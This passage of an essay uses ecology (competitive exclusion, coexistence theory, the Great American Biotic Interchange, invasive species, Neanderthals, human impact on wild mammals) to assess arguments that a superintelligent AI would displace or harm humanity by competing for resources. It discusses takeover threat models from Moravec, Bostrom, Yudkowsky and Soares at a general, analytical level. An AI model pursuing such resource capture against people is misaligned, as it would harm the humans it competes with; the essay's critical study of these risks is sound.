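Competition can also produce the differences that let species share resources. In character displacement, two species evolve to become less alike where they live together. Peter and Rosemary Grant, biologists who spent decades measuring finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, reported a well-documented case in 2006. During a drought in 1977, small seeds ran out, and medium ground finches with large beaks survived best because they could crack large seeds. A bigger species, the large ground finch, settled on the island a few years later. When another severe drought came in 2003 and 2004, the large ground finches ate most of the large seeds. This time the large-beaked medium finches died in greater numbers, and the average beak in the next generation was smaller. The two species then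 overlapped less in beak size because many of the medium finches with beaks closest in size to those of the large finches had starved.

A resource that only one competitor uses can still increase the pressure on the other. Chesson points out that when such a resource becomes more plentiful, the species that uses it multiplies and then takes more of the resources the two share. Their overlap falls a little, but the fitness difference grows by more, so the other species can die out without directly losing any of its own food supply. The same happens when a species that thrives in one habitat spills over into the next. An AI population with its own source of energy, such as sunlight collected in space, could likewise put more pressure on anything it still shared with people.

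### Many species on few resources

Hundreds of species of plankton can live in water where only a few nutrients are scarce. If species can't outnumber resources, most of these should have disappeared. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton in 1961. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* (Kang, Niu and Wang, 2024) puts the number of plankton species in the sunlit ocean at over 150,000, counting only those whose cells have a nucleus.

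Competitors may be able to coexist partly because they have more resources than were counted. Many microbes live on each other's waste, so a community that receives a single kind of sugar may contain many kinds of food. Populations can also keep rising and falling indefinitely, and a rule that assumes steady numbers doesn't apply to them. Kang and colleagues cite a Baltic plankton community whose numbers fluctuated chaotically for six years.

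Hutchinson suggested that conditions change too fast for competition to finish. One species has the advantage in spring and another in summer, and neither has time to eliminate the other. But alternating advantages on their own only slow exclusion down. If one species does slightly better over the whole year, it still wins eventually. For coexistence to be stable, the changes have to help whichever species is rare.

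Chesson showed how competitors can share a limited resource through what he called the storage effect. In a hypothetical forest with no free space, a tenth of the trees of each species die every year, and seedlings fill the gaps in proportion to the seeds each species produces. In half of the years, a tree of species 1 makes four times as many seeds as a tree of species 2, and in the other half it makes a quarter as many. If species 1 becomes rare, then in a good year it keeps 90% of its trees and gains seedlings equal to 40% of its numbers, so it grows by 30%. In a bad year it keeps 90% and gains 2.5%, so it shrinks by 7.5%. After one good year and one bad year, it is 20% larger (1.3 × 0.925 = 1.20). Species 2 would recover in the same way if it became rare.

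If every tree died each year, species 1 would quadruple in a good year, shrink by a factor of four in a bad one, and end up where it started. Because adult trees live for many years, they carry the gains of good years through the bad ones. Dormant seeds in the soil can do the same for desert flowers.

There is some evidence for this outside models. Kang and colleagues describe an analysis of three decades of records from a Kansas prairie, which found that year-to-year changes in climate helped three dominant grasses coexist. A full experimental test has to show both that populations store their gains and that a species meets less competition in its good years when it is rare. According to Hawlena, few experiments check both.

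A weaker competitor can also survive if it has somewhere to live where the stronger one does badly. Gause prevented this by stirring his tubes. Chesson notes that separate habitats work like separate resources as long as the food in each is eaten and replaced locally. If the food moves freely between habitats, the stronger competitor can use up a refuge's supply without entering it.

A weaker species can even survive without any place of its own, by reaching empty places first. Suppose that storms clear a tenth of all sites each year, and that the stronger species takes over any of the weaker one's sites it reaches. If each site held by the stronger species could found 0.2 new ones a year when all other sites were empty, that species ends up holding half of all sites, because each of its sites then founds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 new ones a year, which replaces the 0.1 lost to storms. The weaker species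 loses a tenth of its sites each year to storms and another tenth to the stronger species, and it has only half the sites to spread into. It survives if its colonising rate is above 0.4, more than twice the stronger species' rate, because at 0.4 its new sites (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) would only just replace those it loses.

This protection is fragile. If the stronger species doubles its colonisation rate to 0.4, it fills three quarters of the sites, and the weaker one then needs a rate above 1.6 to survive. Bostrom's superintelligence, with probes that copy themselves wherever they land, would be both the stronger competitor and the faster coloniser, so the weaker side could not survive by colonising faster.

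Predators sometimes keep a stronger species from crowding out its competitors. In 1966 the American ecologist Robert Paine reported that after he removed the starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State, the mussels they had been eating spread over the rock and displaced other animals and seaweeds. The number of species fell from 15 to 8.

Weakening the stronger competitor isn't enough for stable coexistence, however. In the earlier R* example, species A could live on 1 unit of food and species B needed 2. If a predator raises A's death rate from 0.2 to 0.4 but doesn't affect B's, A's R* rises to about 2.7 and B drives A to extinction. For both species to last, the predator has to eat less of each one as it becomes scarce, as some predators do by switching to whichever prey is more common.

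Chesson also warns against assuming that predators protect diversity. Two prey species with entirely different diets can harm each other if they share a predator, because each helps to feed the animal that kills the other. Ecologists call this apparent competition, and it can eliminate one of the species from an area, just as competition for food can.

### Neutral theory

Some ecologists have explained diversity without relying on niche differences. Neutral theory, which Stephen Hubbell set out in a 2001 book, assumes that every individual has the same prospects whatever its species. In Chesson's terms, the overlap and the fitness ratio are both exactly 1. Populations then drift up and down through chance births and deaths. In a closed community, a species with 1% of the individuals has a 1% chance of being the last one left. But extinctions can be slow enough for new species and immigrants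 to replace those lost.

In Pacific Standard's *A Question of Biodiversity*, plant ecologist Jonathan Levine compared the two kinds of coexistence to competition between companies. Mercedes and Hyundai both survive because they sell to different customers. United and American Airlines sell much the same thing but are so evenly matched that neither can drive the other out of business.

Neutral models reproduce the mix of common and rare species in some real communities surprisingly well, but niche models can produce very similar patterns, as Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007) explain in *A niche for neutrality*. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for neutrality than it seems. They treat neutrality as one extreme of Chesson's theory and recommend measuring how far real communities are from that extreme.

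Purves and Turnbull (2010) argue in *Different but equal* that no community of visibly different species is likely to be neutral. Plants that live together differ enormously in lifespan, size and number of seeds, and these differences would have to cancel out almost perfectly for the species to be equal competitors. A tree that lives 100 years and makes 10 seeds a year leaves 1,000 seeds, the same as one that lives 10 years and makes 100 a year. If the long-lived tree makes 11 a year instead, it leaves 10% more and gradually takes over. This is a convincing argument against exact equality, so neutral theory offers little comfort to anyone facing a much stronger competitor, especially since even perfectly equal species have nothing to help them recover when they become rare.

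### A field test in California

In *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009) tested whether niche differences were maintaining diversity in a real community. They studied ten species of small annual plants that grow in California on serpentine, a type of rock that makes unusual soil. The plants look fairly similar, but their roots range from 50 to 169 centimetres deep, and they shed their seeds at different times between April and August.

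Every community in the main comparison began with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided equally by weight among the ten species. In the ten control plots, the researchers collected all the seed at the end of the season, added an estimate of the seeds still alive in the soil, scaled the mixture back to 15 grams per square metre and sowed it in a fresh plot nearby.

Nobody can physically remove a plant's niche, so the researchers used a model for another ten plots. They measured germination, seed survival and seed production, and calculated how fast each species' population would have grown if every plant had limited its own species and its competitors equally. They then sowed the next year's plots in the calculated proportions. The plants still grew in real soil, but the species' numbers changed from year to year as if niche differences didn't exist.

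After two generations, diversity was a third lower in these plots than in the controls. The measure, the Shannon index, is higher when there are more species and when their numbers are more even. Levine and HilleRisLambers also ran 100,000 simulations of ten identical species and found that the probability of luck alone producing the gap was below 1 in 10,000. In their model without niche differences, one sage, *Salvia columbariae*, made up 99.9% of the community within 15 years, or 29 years by an alternative calculation. In a separate experiment that varied how common each species was, the plants' populations grew faster when they were rare, as stable coexistence requires.

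This is strong evidence that niche differences had an effect, although the size of the effect depends on the model used to set the seed mixtures. The researchers compared eight models and chose the one that best fitted their measurements. Levine told Pacific Standard that about 90% of his colleagues seemed to find the work elegant and about 10% didn't believe it. The experiment removed every niche difference at once, so it can't show whether rooting depth, timing or something else mattered most.

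### How often niche differences are large enough

Large comparisons since then have mostly had similar results. Buche, Spaak and colleagues (2022) combined estimates for 1,018 pairs of species in *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups*. The pairs that the models predicted would coexist were distinguished by how differently the two species lived, not by how evenly matched they were.

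Species in some communities have larger niche differences than they need to coexist. *Coexistence of perennial plants* found that the stabilising effects in one plant community were much stronger than needed to offset its small fitness differences. When the researchers removed those effects from their model, every inferior competitor died out, but this took 300 to 400 years.

Two species that coexist in one place may not coexist in another. In *Competition contributes to both warm and cool range edges*, Lyu and Alexander (2022) grew seven lowland and seven highland plant species at three heights in the Swiss Alps and used their growth to predict which pairs could coexist. At the highest site, 63% of the pairs of highland species were predicted to coexist, against 40% at the lowest. Pairs of one lowland and one highland species did best at the middle site, where 58% were predicted to coexist.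 Without neighbours, most of the species could have survived at all three sites, so competition rather than climate kept many highland species off the lower slopes. The percentages are rough because they come from fitted models and some are based on only a handful of pairs.

Fitness differences sometimes matter more than niche differences. In *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, a laboratory study of baker's yeast and a bacterium, the fitness difference accounted for 48% of the variation in how strongly the two coexisted, and the niche difference for 8.5%. *The dimensionality of plant–plant competition*, a 2026 analysis of 12 plant communities, found far fewer independent ways of dividing the environment than there were species. Changes in local conditions added more of these ways, which fits the idea that variation helps competitors coexist.

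These studies don't show how likely an arbitrary pair of competitors is to coexist. Ecologists tend to study organisms that live in similar ways and often already coexist, and any species that a much stronger rival eliminated long ago is missing from the sample. A fitness difference as large as the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect between a superintelligence and humans would be far outside the range of most of this evidence.

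### Problems with the framework

Niche and fitness differences can change together. In the worked example above, changing only a₂₁ raised both the overlap and the fitness ratio. *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (Song, Barabás and Saavedra, 2019) shows that such joint changes are almost unavoidable once a model includes the resources themselves.

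Suppose that food comes in a range of sizes and is most plentiful in the middle. Species 1 specialises in the middle size, and species 2 in food two units larger. Each species' diet has a spread (standard deviation) of 1 unit. Song and colleagues' formulas give an overlap of 0.37, so species 2 survives if species 1 is less than 2.7 times as fit. When the food supply has a spread of 2 units, species 1 is 1.5 times as fit and both persist. When the spread is only half a unit, there is so little large food that species 1 is almost 5 times as fit, and species 2 dies out even though neither diet has changed.

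A slight difference between two species usually makes coexistence less likely than no difference. If two identical species come to differ by a small amount, their fitness ratio changes in proportion to that amount, but their niche overlap changes in proportion to its square. A shift of 0.1 changes the fitness ratio by on the order of 0.1 and the overlap by on the order of 0.01. One of two nearly identical species therefore tends to exclude the other, and a species must move substantially away from its competitor before it is safe from exclusion.

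Song and colleagues conclude that niche and fitness differences summarise the effects of competition and don't cause coexistence. This seems right, but the inequality still gives exactly the same predictions as the raw crowding coefficients for two species that obey the Lotka–Volterra equations. However, we can't tell from a large niche difference alone what produces it or whether it would persist if the environment changed.

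Measurement is another problem. *Different measures of niche and fitness differences tell different tales* describes several rival methods for measuring these differences and notes that there is little guidance on how the methods differ. Armitage (2024) re-examined a study that predicted how changes in rainfall would affect which plants could coexist. The predictions depended on the choice of model, and most of the predicted changes had relatively weak support once he carried the measurement uncertainty through to the result.

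Measuring every interaction is impractical in grasslands with dozens of species, so Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) used proxies in *Slope Aspect Modulates Alpine Meadow Spatial Homogeneity Through Niche Differences*. They took uneven species abundances as a sign of large fitness differences. But abundances in a stable community also depend on niche overlap, so an uneven community doesn't necessarily have large fitness differences.

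The inequality also applies only to two competitors. With three or more, testing whether each can recover when rare may lead to the wrong conclusion about coexistence. Song and colleagues point out that a successful newcomer can cause other extinctions, which can later lead to its own, and that some species can persist together although none could return after being lost. Three species can also coexist with each outcompeting one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, even if no two could coexist without the third.

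Adding competitors doesn't generally make sharing easier. *Fitness differences, not niche differences, limit species richness* proves that when species interact only in pairs, the average fitness difference grows with the number of species while the average niche difference stays the same.

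## What happened when species met stronger competitors?

Models can show when a weaker competitor could survive, but not how often one does survive the arrival of a much stronger one. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought weaker species hardly ever do. His claim became widely known when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000).

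"Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," Moravec wrote in his book *Robot*. His example was South America. By his account, sea separated it from North America ten million years ago, and it was full of marsupials, mammals that usually carry their young in a pouch. Then the Isthmus of Panama rose, and placental mammals, whose young develop for longer in the womb, arrived from the north. They had slightly more effective metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems, and they eliminated almost all the marsupials in "only a few thousand years".

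Moravec expected superior robots to affect humans in the same way if markets were completely free. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would "incidentally" raise prices beyond what people could pay. People would be displaced without conflict, because they could no longer afford the necessities of life. Joy also quotes Moravec's qualification that real markets aren't completely free, so governments could tax the robots' output and support people comfortably, "perhaps for a long while".

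Moravec specified the advantages, the place and the timescale, so his example isn't circular and we can test it against palaeontologists' evidence.

### The mammals of South America

Biologists call the exchange of animals and plants between North and South America the Great American Biotic Interchange. Moravec was right that northern mammals did very well in the south and that many native mammals died out, but most of the rest of his account was wrong.

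Most of South America's native mammals were placentals, not marsupials. The fossil data that Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022) compiled for *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators* include 477 species of native hoofed mammals and 397 species of sloths, armadillos and their relatives, all placentals, compared with 264 species of marsupials and their close relatives. Moravec mentions pouched equivalents of deer, but the South American animals most like deer were also placentals.

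The two faunas also met gradually. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) collected 325 records of species crossing between the continents. Crossings began sporadically about 23 million years ago, became continuous from about 15 million years ago, and grew more frequent as the climate cooled. The land bridge, completed about 3 million years ago, sped up this exchange.

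In *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020) used almost 20,000 fossils to work out why northern mammals came to make up so much of the southern fauna. They found that native mammals died out faster in South America, which lost native genera (groups of closely related species) at a rate of 0.32 per genus per million years between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago, compared with 0.18 in North America. They also tested whether northern mammals crossed more readily or produced more new genera after arriving, but neither rate differed significantly between the continents.

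The number of native South American genera fell by 52% from its earlier peak and kept falling afterwards. This loss was huge, but well short of near-total elimination. Descendants of northern immigrants make up less than half (45%) of South America's living mammal genera. Marsupials also survived. South America still has around a hundred species of opossum, and one kind has spread as far north as Canada.

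Several things could have killed off the native species. The climate became cooler and drier, and a meteorite struck what is now Argentina about 3.3 million years ago. Around that time, 37% of genera and 53% of species disappeared from the Pampas, the Argentine grasslands. Most of the fossils from this period come from southern South America, so a regional disaster there could strongly affect the figures for the whole continent.

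Carrillo and colleagues consider predation a more plausible cause of the native hoofed mammals' disappearance than competition. These animals had evolved without cats, dogs or other placental carnivores, whereas the hoofed mammals arriving from the north had lived alongside them for millions of years. Of 62 immigrant genera, 21 were carnivores and 21 were even-toed hoofed mammals such as deer and llamas. This pattern is consistent with predation, but the explanation is still a hypothesis. Carrillo's summary for general readers, *The puzzling history of South American mammals* in TheScienceBreaker, describes the cause of the disappearances as an open question.

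The closest match to Moravec's story is the sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of marsupials that ranged from 250 grams to more than 200 kilograms. Palaeontologists long believed that northern carnivores had outcompeted them. Tarquini and colleagues estimated how fast sparassodont species appeared and died out, then checked whether those rates changed with the number of rival predators, the number of prey species, or the climate.

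The sparassodonts' decline began about 17 million years ago, roughly 10 million years before any northern carnivore arrived. The first arrivals were relatives of raccoons that ate a mixed diet, and sparassodont extinctions didn't speed up when they came. Cats, dogs and weasels can't have outcompeted the sparassodonts, because they reached South America only after the sparassodonts were extinct. Tarquini and colleagues linked the decline to the loss of prey, falling temperatures and the rise of the Andes, but not to any group of rival predators. The cooling may have hurt predators and prey separately, so it is hard to say which of these mattered most, and these links are much weaker evidence than the timing.

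*No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) adds a little support. It compared the climates in which the sabre-toothed sparassodont *Thylacosmilus* and two northern sabre-toothed cats lived. One cat's climate range overlapped considerably with that of *Thylacosmilus*, but no fossils place the two in the same region. The other cat lived in South America, but its climate range overlapped very little with that of *Thylacosmilus*. The main comparison used only 12 fossil records of *Thylacosmilus* and 16 of the cats, so the lack of evidence for competition is only weak evidence that they didn't compete.

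### Introduced species

People have repeatedly exposed species to new competitors by carrying other species around the world. *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species* (2026) reports at least 37,000 established non-native species, including over 3,500 that spread and cause harm.

*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) reports that introduced species were one of the causes in 261 of 782 animal extinctions (33%) and 39 of 153 plant extinctions (25%). No other cause, including hunting and farming, contributed to as many. The 2026 review gives a lower figure of about 16% for all documented extinctions. That figure seems to come from a 2023 assessment by the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, which used 16% for cases where invasive species were the only cause and 60% for cases where they were one cause among several.

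None of these counts shows how often competition was responsible, because "invasive species" includes both predators, such as a cat that eats native birds, and competitors, such as a bird that eats the same food as native birds. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* concludes that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to cause extinctions, and that species living only on islands are the most vulnerable. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, also judged from theory and data that competition from introduced species was unlikely to be a common cause of extinction compared with habitat loss and interactions such as predation.

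According to *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions at the Species and Subspecies Level* (2012), introduced species have driven birds extinct mainly by eating adults, eggs or chicks, and rats and cats did the most damage. Some of the harm is indirect. In Hawaii, foraging pigs can harm native birds without eating them or their food, because the pigs alter the habitat in ways that help introduced mosquitoes spread, and the mosquitoes carry malaria and pox to the birds.

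Even predation can be hard to prove as the cause of an extinction. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026) estimated that extinct Australian mammals were last recorded an average of 41 years after cats arrived and 4 years after foxes did. However, *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions of Australia's endemic mammals* (2025) questions whether the two predators were to blame. It argues that a widely cited comparison of introduced and native predators depended heavily on four poison-baiting studies that had no data on the predators. It does find one argument for blaming foxes and cats compelling, which is that the losses seem to be concentrated among animals of the size they hunt.

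Plants offer a better test of competition, since they rarely eat one another. In *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, Downey and Richardson (2016) found no native plant extinction for which introduced plants were entirely or directly responsible. The figure of 39 plant extinctions is consistent with this, because it covers introduced species of every kind, including grazing animals, and includes extinctions to which other causes contributed.

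Downey and Richardson don't find this reassuring. They describe extinction as the last of six thresholds. First a population shrinks, then a site loses its last living plants, and then its buried seeds. Next the species loses its last living plants anywhere in the wild, then its last wild seeds, and finally its last cultivated plants and stored seeds. They give plenty of evidence that introduced plants push natives across the early thresholds. At a New Zealand site invaded by the vine *Clematis vitalba*, 24% of native plant species could no longer be found after 26 years. The vine had eliminated 37% of the small, non-woody species but no tall tree species.

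The rest of the process may take centuries. Some seeds can survive in soil for over 400 years, and many introduced species arrived much more recently. Ecologists call the losses still to come an extinction debt. Exclusion was similarly slow in the earlier model of perennial plants.

Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018) explain in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* how competition could eventually drive native plants extinct. Weaker natives that survive by reaching empty sites first can lose that advantage, because people bring in some strong competitors repeatedly and in large quantities, often without their natural enemies.

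A cocklebur native to Europe and Asia has almost vanished from those regions, where an American relative is now widespread. *Interspecific competition with the American Xanthium orientale L.* (2025) describes garden experiments in which the native plants grew less and produced fewer ripe fruits beside the American ones, two years in a row. Competition probably contributed to the decline, though garden experiments can't show how much.

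### Neanderthals

Of the weaker competitors humans have faced, the most closely matched were the Neanderthals, another kind of human. They lived in Europe and western Asia for about 400,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, as modern humans moved into the same areas. In *The Limits to AIs*, the chemist Ugo Bardi treats their disappearance as an instance of Gause's principle and applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that our ancestors displaced the other human species by occupying so much of their niche that no room was left, not by exterminating them.

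In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) argued in detail that competition with modern humans drove Neanderthals extinct. They combined the locations of archaeological sites with simulations of past climates and found that the two groups lived in similar conditions. If the climate still suited Neanderthals in places they abandoned, competition becomes a more likely explanation for their disappearance.

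But modern humans arrived in small numbers, and Neanderthals were already established. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki published a model of how the newcomers could have outcompeted them anyway. They added culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations. Culture allows the same land to support more people, and a larger population can in turn maintain more culture.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a valley can feed either 1,000 Neanderthals or 1,000 modern humans, and each individual uses as much of the other group's food as 1.2 members of that group would. If a few modern humans arrive when 1,000 Neanderthals live there, they face as much competition as 1,200 modern humans would create. The valley feeds only 1,000, so the newcomers die out. If better tools let the valley feed 1,500 modern humans, they multiply instead. Once there are 1,500 of them, any remaining Neanderthals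 face as much competition as 1,800 Neanderthals would create in a valley that feeds only 1,000, so the Neanderthals die out.

In the full model, a large enough cultural advantage lets a small group displace a bigger one, even if the two are equally intelligent. The model shows that this was possible but doesn't establish that it happened.

A year later, Feldman helped develop a rival explanation. In *A parsimonious neutral model*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) assumed that neither group had any advantage. In their model, both populations rose and fell by chance, but modern humans kept arriving from Africa and could replace any who died out in Europe. Neanderthals had no such reserve, so given enough time they were bound to die out.

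Neanderthals might have died out even without a competitor. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, modelled three dangers for small populations: inbreeding, bad luck, and Allee effects, in which individuals do worse when few others are around, for instance because they struggle to find mates. These dangers might have been enough to cause the extinction even if Neanderthals had been identical to modern humans. In a survey, *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (2021), researchers also favoured demography as the main cause.

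These explanations can overlap, because competition is more dangerous to a population that is already small. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity* (2023) links how long the two groups coexisted to the supply of large plant-eating animals, and describes a slower and less straightforward process than sudden replacement.

Modern humans probably displaced the Neanderthals, at least in part, but the evidence doesn't show that they did so through war. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP and Neanderthal territorial habitability* (2025) notes that nobody has substantiated the idea of direct confrontations, though modern humans could have harmed Neanderthals just by occupying the best places. The two groups also had children together, and many people alive today have some Neanderthal ancestry.

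### Humans and other mammals

The record is far clearer for other mammals, particularly in recent centuries. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that wild land mammals weigh about 22 million tonnes in total. Humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and livestock about 630 million, which together is roughly 46 times the weight of wild land mammals.

The wild figure is uncertain because nobody can count most species directly. Critics used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. *Reply to Santini et al.* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) objected that about 85% of that weight came from only 10 species and that the method gave unreasonably large populations. Even if the 55 million tonnes were right, humans and livestock would together weigh more than 18 times as much.

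A newer estimate, published by Greenspoon's team in 2025, includes sea mammals. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Since then, the wild total has fallen by more than half, while the combined weight of humans and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes.

Wild mammals lost out to people and livestock even though the total biomass of large land mammals grew, so the contest was not zero-sum. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* (2023) discusses an estimate that this total, including people and livestock, is now about 4.5 times what it was before the extinctions of the last ice age, but warns that the earlier figure is very uncertain. If the estimate is even roughly right, farming made the land support far more mammals, but wild mammals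 still lost because growth in the total helps the weaker party only if it gets some of that growth.

Extinction counts alone would miss most of the decline. *Circling the drain* (2022) puts the number of vertebrate species known to have disappeared from the wild since about 1500 at just under 700. Tens of thousands of vertebrate species exist, so most have survived, though many have far fewer members and much less land.

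People caused these losses in two very different ways, the first of which is deliberate killing. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* (2026) estimates that people in the region ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, mostly from mammals. That is more than half the estimated weight of mammals in the region's forests in 2000. Whaling is another example, and a major reason sea mammals have declined so steeply since the 1850s. Whalers wanted the whales' bodies and weren't competing with them for food. This is closer to the danger Soares describes when he says an AI could harvest living things for energy.

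Stronger competitors can also harm other species by taking their land. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* (2024) reports that livestock farming occupies more than a quarter of the world's land surface, and that researchers blame the global decline in biodiversity mainly on changes in land use and other human impacts. A farmer who turns a forest into pasture may never see most of the animals that lived there, but they still lose their food and shelter.

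The two causes often work together. A new road into a forest brings both settlers and hunters, and a population squeezed into a small area is easier to wipe out by hunting. For older extinctions, researchers may not be able to separate people's role from other causes. North America lost about 38 genera of mammals near the end of the last ice age, with large animals hit hardest. *Expanding the Zooarchaeology by Mass Spectrometry reference library for North American mammals* (2026) describes the relative roles of humans and climate as still "fiercely debated".

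### The species that did well

Some species have flourished because of people. Wheat and rice cover land that once held wild plants, and cattle, pigs and sheep far outnumber their wild relatives. If success is measured only by numbers, domestication has been very good for these species.

Domestication looks worse from the animal's side. Farmers decide which animals breed, how much space they have and when they die, and a pig bred for meat usually dies within its first year. The animals' numbers also depend on demand, so the number of working horses fell when engines replaced them. Being useful to a stronger party can therefore protect a population without giving its members good lives.

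Joy quotes a similar fear about humans from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski imagined a kindly elite that controlled the machines and looked after everyone else, leaving them "reduced to the status of domestic animals". That elite was human, but the same could apply to people under an AI that kept them fed and made all the decisions.

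Rats have done well even though nobody breeds the ones in a city's sewers and people spend a lot of money trying to kill them. They survive because they reproduce fast, eat almost anything and live in places that are hard to reach. Humans breed slowly and need farms, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures, so we would be much worse at living on the margins of another civilisation.

Older forms of life don't always disappear when more complex ones evolve. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article, points out that bacteria persisted after plants and animals appeared. Some went on living much as before, and others moved into animals' guts. But plants and animals never had much use for most of the places where bacteria live, an advantage that humans may not share.

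### How much this tells us about AI

Moravec's general claim is wrong. Many species have survived encounters with stronger competitors, and clear cases of extinction through competition alone are rare. Palaeontologists no longer support his account of the marsupials, so it can't serve as proof that AI will displace humanity.

But a low rate of extinction among native plants shouldn't make anyone confident that humans would survive competition with a superintelligence. An introduced grass is only somewhat better than its neighbours at getting light or water, and it can't seek out the last survivors. Many natives have survived so far because they had a refuge or because the grass spread slowly. An AI that could plan and build might reach the refuges and act much faster. The evidence from introduced species is therefore much less relevant to the AI systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares than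 to ones only slightly more capable than people.

The history of humans and other mammals is a better guide to what happens when the gap in ability is large. Most of the people who cleared land had nothing against the animals on it, but they still displaced them on a huge scale. A stronger party's concern for the weaker can also matter. Governments have created national parks and banned most whaling, and some whale populations have grown again. But that concern often came late, and wild mammals are left with a small share of the land.

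Unlike elephants facing humans, people facing AI can design it, make contracts, pass laws and study what it is likely to do next, at least while AI systems still depend on people. People can also learn about a new danger in an afternoon, whereas island birds that had never met a cat needed many generations to evolve a fear of cats. These differences are a reason to expect humans to do better than the animals did, provided they act before the gap in ability becomes too large.

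Researchers can explain the Neanderthals' disappearance with competition from modern humans, with migration and luck, or with small numbers alone. Because there are so many possible causes, we can't use the case to learn what superior intelligence does to a rival, even though the comparison is appealing because both sides could plan and make tools. Humanity also now has more than eight billion people, while the Neanderthal population was small and scattered.

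Moravec forecast that robot industries would bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford to live. This forecast doesn't depend on what happened to the marsupials. They had no money, property or government, so we can't tell from their history whether people would be priced out. That depends on what people own, what they can still sell, and whether governments can keep taxing the robots.

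## How far do humans and AI need the same resources?

Moravec's forecast that machines will price people out holds only if machines and people bid for the same resources, as step 2 of the resource argument assumes. In ecological terms, how much their niches overlap depends heavily on how large AI becomes.

### Nine resources compared

Today's AI systems run on chips in data centres. The table compares what these systems need with what people need.

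| Resource | Do both need it? | Are there substitutes? | Does it limit either now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes. People need food and fuel, and AI needs electricity. | AI can use electricity from any source. People can switch fuels but still have to eat. | Both, in places. New data centres wait for power, and hundreds of millions of people have no electricity. |
| Land | Yes, but people need far more, mainly for farming. | AI can use deserts and perhaps orbit. People can raise crop yields. | People in some farming regions. AI rarely, except where residents object. |
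| Fresh water | People always do. AI needs it for some kinds of cooling, power generation and chip-making. | AI can use air cooling or recycled water. People can desalinate seawater, at a cost in energy. | People in dry regions, and some data-centre sites. |
| Minerals | Yes | Recycling, and other metals for some uses | AI at times, when exporting countries restrict supplies. |
| Food | Only people | None | Hundreds of millions of people go hungry, largely because of poverty and war. |
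| Oxygen | Only people, apart from power plants that burn fuel | None for people | Neither |
| A narrow temperature range | People and their crops. Chips tolerate much more heat. | Air conditioning, but not for open fields | People in the hottest places |
| Chips | AI directly. People rely on them in phones, cars and hospitals. | Older chips, for some tasks | AI. Memory chips are scarce. |
| Cooling | Yes | Air, water or other liquids | Both, in places. |

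AI doesn't need food, oxygen or mild weather, but it can use the land, water and sunlight that food comes from. It could therefore have a strong interest in farmland. A hectare of wheat yielding 5 tonnes a year supplies food energy at an average rate of about 2 kilowatts, enough for roughly 20 people. The same hectare covered by a solar farm in a sunny place would supply about 100 kilowatts of electricity.

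People could lose oxygen or mild temperatures as a mere side effect, as in MIRI's scenario of machines that multiply until the planet overheats.

AI also has more substitutes for the resources it uses than people do. It can run on nuclear power in a desert, whereas people can't live on electricity unless they use it to make food. Given a reason, AI or its owners could therefore reduce the overlap in resource needs much more easily than humanity could.

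### What data centres use now

The main source of figures is the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the IEA published in April 2026, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, including for email, video and banking as well as AI. The total grew by 17% in a year, while use by data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure of 447 terawatt-hours for 2025.

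In November the IEA projected data-centre electricity demand of about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which counts policies that governments have firmly developed even if they are not yet in force (Evans 2026, *IEA*).

Data centres' 485 terawatt-hours a year is an average of about 55 gigawatts, or a fourteenth of the 800 gigawatts that all human bodies run on. By 2030, data centres would average 114 gigawatts, or a seventh of what human bodies use. This comparison understates human energy use because it leaves out farming, transport, heating and everything else people use energy for.

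Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA puts total demand at 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 33,600 in 2030. Data centres' share would therefore rise from 1.7% to 3%, and they would account for about a tenth of the growth in demand.

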